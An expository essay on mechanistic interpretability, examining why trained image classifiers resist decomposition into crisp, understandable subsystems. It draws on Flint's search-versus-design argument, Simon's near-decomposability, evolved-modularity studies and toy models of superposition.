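# Why neural networks resist decomposition into crisp subsystems, and how far inspectable machine learning has come

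## What it would take to understand an image classifier by its parts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and puts out a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Most modern ones are neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from an automatic training process rather than a programmer. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* uses a cat-or-dog classifier to show how hard it can be to explain the inner workings of a program whose function is easy to describe. The classifier takes a picture in the right format and returns a label with a probability. A mechanic can open a car, name the main parts, say what each one does and explain how they drive the wheels. When Flint wrote, nobody could do the same for the classifier, and researchers still dispute how close anyone has come.

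Writing a classifier by hand would avoid the problem, but Flint points out that nobody knows how to do it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) says that networks can learn to classify images more accurately than any system people design directly. So anyone who wants both a good classifier and an explanation of how it works has to get the explanation from the trained network, or change how the network is trained.

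### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer of the network passes convolutional filters over this grid. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. In a greyscale picture where black is 0 and white is 1, this filter gives a sum of 0 over a patch of even grey and 3 over a patch with a black left column and a white right column. Large sums therefore mark the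 places where the picture changes from dark to light from left to right, so the filter detects one kind of edge.

Each filter yields a new grid of numbers, a channel, and a layer has many channels side by side. A single unit in this arrangement is a neuron, and the number it puts out for a given picture is its activation:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant that sets a threshold. The last step, called ReLU, turns any negative total into zero. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. All positions in a channel share the same weights, so researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron, with an activation at every position.

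Each layer after the first processes the previous layer's channels in the same way that the first layer processes the pixels. Neurons in later layers draw on larger areas of the picture and respond to more complicated things. The final layer gives one score for each possible label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. It then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, turns the random weights into a working classifier over many repetitions.

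InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, is the standard network for this kind of study. It sorts pictures into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About a hundred of those categories are dog breeds. The network has around 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one, and 1,056 of them are in the first five layers. A small group of people can look at every one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the attempt to reverse engineer this network as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Although the network is long obsolete as a product, Nick Cammarata returned to it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He describes a retrained version with an improved design as the first non-trivial network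 he feels he mostly understands.

### Features, and two ways of probing them

A feature is a property of the input image that a network represents. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks. They found edges and curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, and floppy ears and wheels in the later ones. Sometimes one neuron represents one feature. A neuron in a middle layer responds to cars because it has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Features joined by weights in this way form a circuit. But a feature doesn't always have its own neuron, so Olah and colleagues define features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, and the direction gives them weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, then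 the feature's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues called the proposal speculative, and much of the later debate is about which directions, if any, are the right ones.

Feature visualization produces a picture of what excites a neuron or direction. It uses the same method as training, but adjusts the pixels of an image instead of the network's weights. Starting from random noise, the program works out how each pixel would have to change to raise the chosen activation, alters all the pixels slightly and repeats. For the curve detectors of InceptionV1, this reliably produces a picture of curves. Olah and colleagues value this as causal evidence, since everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron respond more. But a picture of what excites a neuron most can mislead about what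 else excites it. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and a single synthetic image could easily show only one of these. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, describes a partial remedy, which is to generate a batch of images and reward the program for making them differ. The survey also cites a finding that ordinary photographs which strongly excite a neuron can help people predict its behaviour better than synthetic images do.

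Ablation switches a part off and measures what changes in the output. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of dog pictures and 94% of cat pictures, and holding one neuron at zero lowers its accuracy on dogs to 60% but leaves its accuracy on cats unchanged. The neuron evidently matters for recognizing dogs, and this is stronger evidence than finding that it tends to be active when a dog is present. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. The neuron may be idle, or a second neuron may carry the same information, so that accuracy would drop only if both were switched off. Räuker and colleagues note that the effect of disturbing a neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons are disturbed with it. Some researchers therefore average a neuron's effect over many combinations of other ablations, which takes much more computation. The replacement value also matters.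 A neuron may almost never be at zero in normal use, so many experimenters set it to its average activation instead. Researchers also routinely use ablation on language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off to test explanations of them, and found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

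### What "comprehensible" means

These techniques help explain what part of a network does. Whether many such findings amount to understanding the network depends on the standard used, and Flint proposes one with three steps.

A *helpful story* is an account of an artifact (any made thing) that is both simple and accurate. A simple account is easy for a person to understand, but not necessarily short. Many people can understand a set of linked database tables but struggle with a ring in abstract algebra, although the ring's definition is shorter. An account is accurate if someone who treats the artifact as the account describes it will not be harmed or surprised.

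An *abstraction layer* is "an artifact together with a helpful story about it".

A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer made of parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by a limited amount of further construction, which Flint calls glue. The limit on glue makes the definition useful because someone can check the artifact level by level without keeping more than a fixed amount in mind at any level.

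A car meets all three definitions because its engine has its own manual, and so do the engine's parts. Flint contrasts the car with a tree, which biologists are still studying after centuries.

The cat-or-dog classifier is an abstraction layer, because the story about pictures and labels is simple and, for pictures like those in the tests, accurate. It is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody had a set of parts for it with a helpful story attached to each. The parts may exist and be hard to find, or the network may have no such parts. Flint's definition does not distinguish between these two cases, and most of the later disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

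### What makes a subsystem crisp

Some large systems are easy to divide into parts. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the classic account of why, describes a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Walls that insulate well but imperfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

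Simon described the building by a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. For four cubicles in a row, two to a room, it might look like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 100 & 0 & 0\\
100 & 0 & 2 & 0\\
0 & 2 & 0 & 100\\
0 & 0 & 100 & 0
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The large entries are in two square blocks, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon called a system with such a matrix *nearly decomposable*. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperatures of the cubicles within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the whole building. Nearly decomposable matrices are extremely rare among all conceivable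 matrices but common in nature. Simon thought this property is a large part of why people can understand complex systems, and he suspected that complex systems without it may largely escape human understanding.

The idea carries over to a classifier only in part. A building settles over time, but a picture goes through the layers once, so there is no short run and long run to compare. We can still ask whether the neurons fall into groups, with heavy weights inside each group and light ones between groups. But light weights add up. If all the activations are equal, five hundred weights of 0.01 have the same total effect as five weights of 1.

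In "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules" (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided a small program, which makes an alphabetical index of lines of text, into modules in two ways. In the first version, each processing step had its own module, and every module relied on how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the storage meant changing every module. In the second version, only one module dealt with the storage, and the others used a few commands it provided to get at the text, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Simon measures how strongly two parts interact, and Parnas adds the question of how much the builder of one part must know about the inside of the other. A strong interaction can be harmless if what passes between the parts is easy to state.

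Taken together, Simon, Parnas and Flint supply four conditions for a crisp subsystem:

1. It has a boundary, so that for any neuron, weight or direction one can say whether it belongs.
2. It has a short description that is accurate for all the inputs it will meet.
3. Its coupling to the rest is weak, or simple enough that one can understand the rest without knowing its insides.
4. Its own parts meet the same conditions, down to pieces so small that one can read them directly.

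The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are among the best candidates found so far. They are a family of neurons in one layer, each responding to curves in a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, which also have short descriptions. It is less clear that they meet the third condition, because Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections to other features, and many small weights whose role they do not understand. Whether we can ignore that tail depends on how exact an account we want, and this is the same question as how small Simon's off-block entries have to be.

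### A sorting program and a network that sorts

Flint uses a second example to show what such parts are good for. Suppose someone needs a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and lives depend on its never failing. They could write the program or train a network to do the sorting. Conditions for training are ideal because the right answer is always clear and training examples are free and unlimited.

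Merge sort shows how a written program can be understood by its parts. It cuts a list in two, sorts each half by the same method and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The merging step can be described briefly and accurately as turning two sorted lists into one sorted list. A list of one number is already sorted. These two facts imply that the method works on a list of any length, including lengths that nobody will ever try.

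Even if the network passes every test, the results don't guarantee that it can sort longer lists or larger numbers than the tests contained. To trust it, Flint would try to turn it into something like the written program by following numbers through the operations in each layer, writing pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally checking whether the assembled pseudocode sorts correctly. Flint concedes that the example is lopsided, because sorting has a known direct solution and recognizing dogs does not. A perfect decomposition of a dog classifier could show what the classifier relies on, but it would not end in a proof like the one for merge sort, because there is no definition of a dog against which to prove it correct.

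### Explaining one prediction and explaining the model

Many explanation tools aim for less than a full decomposition. LIME, which is widely used, fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the classifier's output for images similar to a given picture, and highlights the regions that counted most towards the label. It might show that the label "dog" depended mostly on the snout and ears. This explanation is local because it concerns a single prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that a plot of how the output varies on average with one input property counts as global, though it doesn't describe the model's inner structure. They reserve *holistic* for an account of the entire functional structure, which a full decomposition would provide.

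Their example of the difference is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A local explanation would correctly highlight the label but would not explain why the writing outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which makes the error easy to explain and predict. The case supports looking inside networks, but it is weaker support for a holistic account, since knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to explain the error.

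Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by locating parts and intervening on them. Flint, with the unfinished study of the tree in mind, would rather build systems that do not need such study. Between and around these two positions, researchers hold six views of why a trained classifier is so hard to take apart and what to do about it:

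- Training adjusts weights only to get the labels right, so it has no reason to produce parts that people can separate.
- The features are there, but they overlap on shared neurons, a condition known as superposition, and someone has to unmix them before the parts become visible.
- Most individual neurons were readable all along, and faulty network designs and weak tools hid the fact.
- The real parts are pieces of the weights, and studying activations is the wrong place to start.
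- Separable parts will appear only if the designers of a network build them in during training.
- A full decomposition is the wrong target, because more limited kinds of understanding are easier to reach and serve most purposes.

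## The view that training has no reason to produce separable parts

In *Search versus design*, Flint says the classifier is hard to break into parts because of how it was made. People build cars and computer programs by a process that leaves readable parts behind, but Flint sees nothing in training that would produce such parts except luck.

### Design, search and the step between them

Flint calls the first process design, a loop with two phases. In construction, an engineer puts materials together until something works. In factorization, the engineer rearranges the result so that each piece can be described briefly and accurately. For example, a programmer who has written a long, subtle routine for minimizing a function moves it into its own module, documents its inputs and outputs, and can then forget the details. Without factorization, a program ends up like a house where electricians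 keep adding cables and never remove the old ones. Factorizing too early also fails, because people then settle on the parts before they know how the materials behave.

The evidence for this picture is informal. Flint spent about five hours over three days writing a small program, stopping every ten minutes to note what was happening. Most of the work was construction. Flint occasionally split a piece off into its own function, and very little of the work felt like a search through possibilities. One person's diary can't establish how engineers work in general, but the argument requires only that designers sometimes reshape working things so that people can understand them, which few would dispute.

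Search has a loop too, but its phases are construction and evaluation. In training, evaluation computes the loss and its gradient, which describes how the loss responds to each weight, and construction adjusts the weights slightly. Neither phase corresponds to factorization. This is a correct description of ordinary training, because two networks that give the same probabilities for every picture have the same loss on their predictions, however tangled one of them is. But to conclude that training will end at the tangled one, Flint needs two further claims, which have much less support.

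Flint imagines stepping through every valid Python program and finding that nearly all are spaghetti code. Comprehensible networks, Flint writes, are presumably also "a tiny manifold", a thin surface inside the much larger space of networks that an architecture can represent. But the analogy counts all programs, including useless ones, whereas training produces networks that score well. The essay doesn't estimate how many of those networks are comprehensible, which is the number its argument needs. Rarity is also weak evidence by itself, since Simon's nearly decomposable systems are rare among conceivable systems but common in nature.

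Flint also expects that even if training started from a comprehensible network, each gradient step would lead away from the thin surface of such networks unless something held the network there. A random step in a space with millions of dimensions would almost certainly leave that surface. But the training pictures determine the direction of a gradient step, which could in principle run along the surface, although Flint assumes that it doesn't.

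Biologists who simulate evolution on computers provide some support for both claims. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) say such simulations are well known to produce systems nobody can divide into parts. Their explanation is that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score better. Starting from a modular solution doesn't help, because so many possible changes add a link between modules that one of them almost always raises the score. These simulations are small and mostly use random mutation, so they make Flint's assumptions more plausible for classifiers but don't establish them.

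### Organisms as a counterexample

AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on the essay that evolution is a search and that organisms are highly modular at several scales. He expected deep learning to produce fairly modular systems as well. He argued that modules make a search more useful because the search can then change one part with relatively little effect on the rest.

Another commenter was struck by how easy animal anatomy is to understand. An animal has a tube for food with organs attached, bones for structure, muscles that pull and tendons that transmit the force. Someone who knew only that an animal consists of trillions of microscopic machines, and that a search produced it, might expect an impenetrable mesh. A third reader replied that animals become hard to understand just below the level of organs, and that much of medicine is still trial and error.

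Flint agreed with Ngo about modularity but denied that it is enough to make a system comprehensible. Flint wrote that circuits research suggests image classifiers are somewhat modular, yet they remain very hard to tease apart. In Flint's view, comprehensibility also requires stories, meaning accounts of what the parts do, so that nobody has to work it out from scratch. The essay had already acknowledged that trees and human bodies contain subsystems, and suggested that the genome's limited storage pushes natural selection somewhat toward producing them.

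This reply weakens the essay's position more than it seems to. The essay made the stronger claim that search leaves no well-factored structure to find. If trained classifiers do have modules, then people simply don't know enough about them yet, and further research could supply that knowledge.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether an artifact works because of the story about how it works or because of the evaluation used to select it. A designer uses the story to decide what to build, whereas training adjusts a classifier until it produces the right labels, so a story written afterwards plays no part in making it work. Christiano conceded that the line is blurred, since engineers also test and revise. But he thought that searching for a network and a helpful story together would not solve the problem, because the story still wouldn't be the reason the network works,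 and the result might be just as bad for safety.

Flint answered that a story needn't cause anything. An air conditioner runs equally well without its manual, and the manual only has to describe accurately how the machine works. Flint did agree that a search over pairs of artifacts and stories would fail, because nothing in the search could test whether a story was true, and proposed building the artifact and its story together, piece by piece. The two of them disagree about what makes a story valuable but agree that a convincing story isn't enough.

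Ngo's objection also leaves unexplained why real and simulated evolution produce such different results. The essay *Evolution of Modularity* notes that biologists can fuse parts of proteins and the parts still work, or swap receptor circuits so that bacteria follow different chemicals. It calls the outputs of genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer, "a mess". Since both processes are searches, the difference must come from the conditions under which each search runs.

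### Two watchmakers

Simon's classic explanation of why evolution favours subassemblies compares two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and if interrupted, Hora loses only the assembly he is working on.

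Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Hora completes a ten-part assembly without interruption about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Tempus completes a 1,000-part watch about four times in 100,000 attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

The figure is too high by a factor of about two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, gives a corrected calculation. Let $p$ be the chance of interruption and $S_k$ the average number of steps needed to get $k$ parts together. Adding the last part takes $1/(1-p)$ tries on average, and each try needs the other $k-1$ parts in place first. Therefore

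$$S_k = \frac{1 + S_{k-1}}{1-p}, \quad S_0 = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus needs about 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for all 111, so Hora is about 1,973 times as fast. The correction doesn't affect Simon's point that complex things can arise quickly from simple ones, without anyone planning them, if there are stable forms in between. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

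Gradient descent doesn't meet these conditions. Tempus loses work because he adds parts one at a time and an unfinished watch collapses. A classifier has all its weights from the start, and every training step can change all of them. If training stops halfway, the network keeps the performance it has reached and training can resume from there, so there is no collapse for subassemblies to prevent.

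Simon's second example is closer to gradient descent. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The gradient is like the clicks because it gives separate information about every weight. But a dial clicks at the same setting regardless of the other dials, whereas the best value of a weight usually depends on the other weights. Gradient descent can make progress by adjusting all the weights together, without first completing any group of them. This also weakens Ngo's point about isolated changes, because they matter more to a process that tries random mutations and can't calculate their combined effect in advance.

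### Goals that change by parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported simulations in which modules did appear. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, each of which outputs "false" only when both of its inputs are true, to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means exactly one of its two inputs is true. This goal stayed fixed in one condition, while in the other it alternated every 20 generations with (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), which has the same two subproblems but combines them differently.

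In the typical results that Kashtan and colleagues show, the fixed goal produced a compact circuit of 10 gates with no modules. The alternating goals produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and a third that evolution could rewire between AND and OR. Evolution also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goals alternated, and the speedup was greater for harder goals.

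To find out why, Kashtan and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve exactly. It climbs the slope of a fitness function, so it is nearer to gradient descent than the circuit experiments are. A square table of weights, the matrix $A$, turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Fitness falls with the error in the outputs and, much more gently, with the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Two of the matrices that do this are

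$$A_{\text{modular}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{mixed}} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends on one input in the modular matrix and on both inputs in the mixed matrix. The squared weights add up to 2 in the modular matrix and 1 in the mixed one, so the mixed matrix has the higher fitness. The model settles on the mixed matrix, though it drifts there slowly if it starts from the modular one. Flint's assumption about gradient steps therefore holds exactly in this tiny case.

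When the goal alternates with a second one, which is to leave (1, −1) unchanged, the mixed matrix fails because it turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). The modular matrix satisfies both goals, and the model reaches it quickly.

Kashtan and colleagues show that when the goals alternate fast enough, the result is the same as maximizing average fitness over both, so the change over time matters less here than it seems to. The model converges on the modular matrix because no other matrix satisfies both goals. If two goals share a non-modular solution, the model converges on that just as readily.

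Ordinary classifier training has a fixed goal, so a picture of a beagle keeps the same label throughout. The thousand ImageNet categories share subproblems, such as finding fur or wheels, and training poses them all together. The averaging result suggests that this could have the same effect as alternation, but only if the pictures and labels rule out the tangled solutions. A large network can usually fit its training data in a great many ways, and nothing in the model implies that those solutions are modular. Many training recipes also include weight decay, a small penalty on squared weights of the kind that favoured the mixed matrix.

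The effect of varying goals is fragile as well. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. One group that reran the neural-network version did not get the result as published. The effect also depends on the kind of mutation. In the simulations of *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added one. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero close to zero, whereas addition moves it as much as any other. Gradient descent adds to weights, so it is more like the additive mutations, although its steps follow the loss and are not random.

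Bacteria provide some evidence for the effect. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that the modularity of these networks correlates with how often the bacteria's environments change. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) accept this as support but point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, or often enough. They propose a cause that doesn't require changing goals.

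### A price on connections

Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, and they delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection for less wiring would produce modules as a by-product. Their networks received input from an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right, and had to decide whether certain patterns, called objects, were present on both sides. A network can do this by judging each side separately and then combining the two answers.

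In 50 trials, selection depended on performance alone, and in another 50 it also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, since performance presumably matters more in nature. Each trial lasted 25,000 generations. Modularity was then measured with a standard score, Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

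| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from further trials that began with networks that already performed perfectly. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Making mutations more likely to remove connections than to add them did not produce them, even when removal was ten times as likely, because selection had to favour networks with fewer or shorter connections.

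Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found networks with perfect scores throughout the range. Many had high connection costs and weren't modular, while those with the lowest costs were modular. This bears on Flint's claim about numbers, because both readable and tangled networks were among the top scorers. Selecting for low connection cost, in addition to performance, could favor the readable ones.

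*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to modules within modules, which is closer to what Flint means by a comprehensible artifact. Its networks became both modular and hierarchical when there was a penalty on connections, but without the penalty they did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

The retina networks had at most 14 units between the inputs and the output, and their task splits neatly in two. In 44% of the trials with a connection cost, the two sides still didn't end up in separate modules. Moderately modular wiring doesn't prove that the modules have separate functions either, according to *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, which reports that separate functions may require extremely narrow links between modules.

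Ordinary training does not penalise connections in a comparable way. The designers of a classifier decide which units can connect, and training then adjusts the weights without favouring the removal of connections it doesn't need. Convolutional filters keep connections local within the picture, but a standard filter still reads every channel of the previous layer. Weight decay penalises the size of weights, not their number. Ten weights of 0.1 can have the same effect as one weight of 1, but their squares add up to only 0.1 instead of 1, so weight decay favours spreading the work over many small connections. To train a classifier under the pressure that separated the two halves of the retina, its designers have to add that pressure deliberately.

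## The view that features overlap on shared neurons and must be unmixed

Olah and colleagues expected something quite messy when they traced connections in InceptionV1, an ordinary classifier that was not trained to have readable parts. They found circuits they could read, but also neurons that responded to several unrelated things. They suggested that the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. On this view, the parts already exist in an ordinary trained network, and the difficulty is unmixing them.

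### Circuits traced by hand

*Zoom In* makes three claims: that features, understood as directions, are the basic units of a neural network, that people can rigorously study the circuits these features form, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues stated all three more strongly than their evidence allowed. They noted that Theodor Schwann had also made three claims about cells in 1839, and that one of his was badly wrong.

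The claim about different networks had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds a case from a vision transformer, which has a very different design and processes a picture as a set of patches. There, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors into a detector for a more complex curve. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same way. But curves are useful for almost any visual task, so this is weak evidence that networks also share features such as dog heads.

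The curve detectors are also the best evidence that circuits are readable. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of these detectors. If both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc. The later detector therefore adds up evidence of short, correctly angled pieces of curve along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. For a later detector tuned to a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

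Olah and colleagues tested this account by building curve detectors with every weight set by hand. These behaved much like the trained detectors, which would be unlikely if the account had missed the main algorithm. The researchers couldn't rule out that the trained detectors also respond, rarely or weakly, to something else.

A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights between the pathways make evidence for one direction count against the other. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. At the end, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this orderly solution rather than a much cruder detector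 for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. These circuits show that ordinary training can produce parts with functions that can be described, which Flint's argument makes hard to explain. They are selected examples, though, so they don't show how much of the network is this orderly.

One less encouraging finding was a neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They called such neurons polysemantic, although researchers reinterpreted this particular neuron in 2026. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

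The other finding was that the car detector, which combines windows and wheels, connects to a number of neurons in the next layer that mostly seem to detect dogs. That layer has no dedicated car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to distinguish them can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. As long as a dog and a car rarely appear together, later layers can determine which one is present.

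### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has an independent list of the features in InceptionV1, so it is hard to check whether superposition explains these neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The data consist of lists $x$ of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The network compresses each list into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

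$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network assigns to one feature. The entry of $W^{\top}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$, and measures how much feature $j$ leaks into the reading for feature $i$. Nothing leaks if the directions are at right angles, but two dimensions have room for only two such directions.

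Suppose the network has to store five features in two dimensions and gives them arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. The dot product of neighbouring arrows is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of arrows two places apart is cos 144° = −0.809. Let the bias $b$ be −0.309 for every feature, which is just enough to cancel the leak between neighbours. The readings are then as follows:

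| Features present, each with strength 1 | Readings for the features present | Readings for the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.69 | All 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1 and 1 | All 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 and 0 | 0.31 for the one between them, 0 for the others |

When one feature is present, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get a negative total, which ReLU turns into zero. Only the correct feature has a nonzero reading, but that reading is too low. Trained versions correct this by using slightly longer arrows. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature reads exactly 1.

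The network fails in the last row of the table. Each of the two features present gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the network misses both. The absent feature between them receives a leak of 0.309 from each, and the bias cancels only one of these, so the network wrongly detects it.

Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose each feature is present in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others and always with strength 1. If we give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the other three, the expected squared error is about 0.030 per picture. The pentagon with arrows of length 1 reduces this to about 0.006, because two features are seldom present together. If each feature is instead present in half the pictures, the error is 0.75 with two dedicated dimensions and 1.47 with the pentagon, so dedicated dimensions are better.

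The ReLU step is essential because it removes the negative leaks and, together with the bias, the small positive ones. Elhage and colleagues found that without ReLU the network never shares dimensions and keeps only the most important features. With ReLU, each feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is left out, and the changes between these outcomes are abrupt.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also found that networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. The researchers trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare, the network handled more by sharing neurons. For some degrees of rarity, it had both dedicated neurons and highly polysemantic ones,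 much as InceptionV1 does. Many neurons carried one feature strongly and others weakly, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs that excited such a neuron most would think it responded to a single feature.

The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition and offers a reason why. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. They built their artificial data from separate features, each absent from most examples, whereas researchers studying InceptionV1 are trying to find out whether such features exist there.

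### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several others. One is that a layer may have enough neurons for all its features but still not give each feature its own neuron. Suppose one neuron's activation is $A + B$ and another's is $A + 2B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but subtracting the first activation from the second gives $B$ exactly, and $A$ follows. With three features on two neurons, no such calculation works for every combination of strengths, so recovering the features depends on most of them being absent.

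The calculation itself may also require neurons to mix features. A network can multiply two quantities with the identity $xy = \tfrac14[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$. Its neurons then respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$, so they look polysemantic to someone who varies $x$ and $y$ separately.

A network may also represent some things in ways that don't correspond to directions. The essay cites an experiment in which the company Conjecture multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor. This leaves the direction unchanged, so the same features should only have become stronger. But in one case the label changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". The essay still concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see.

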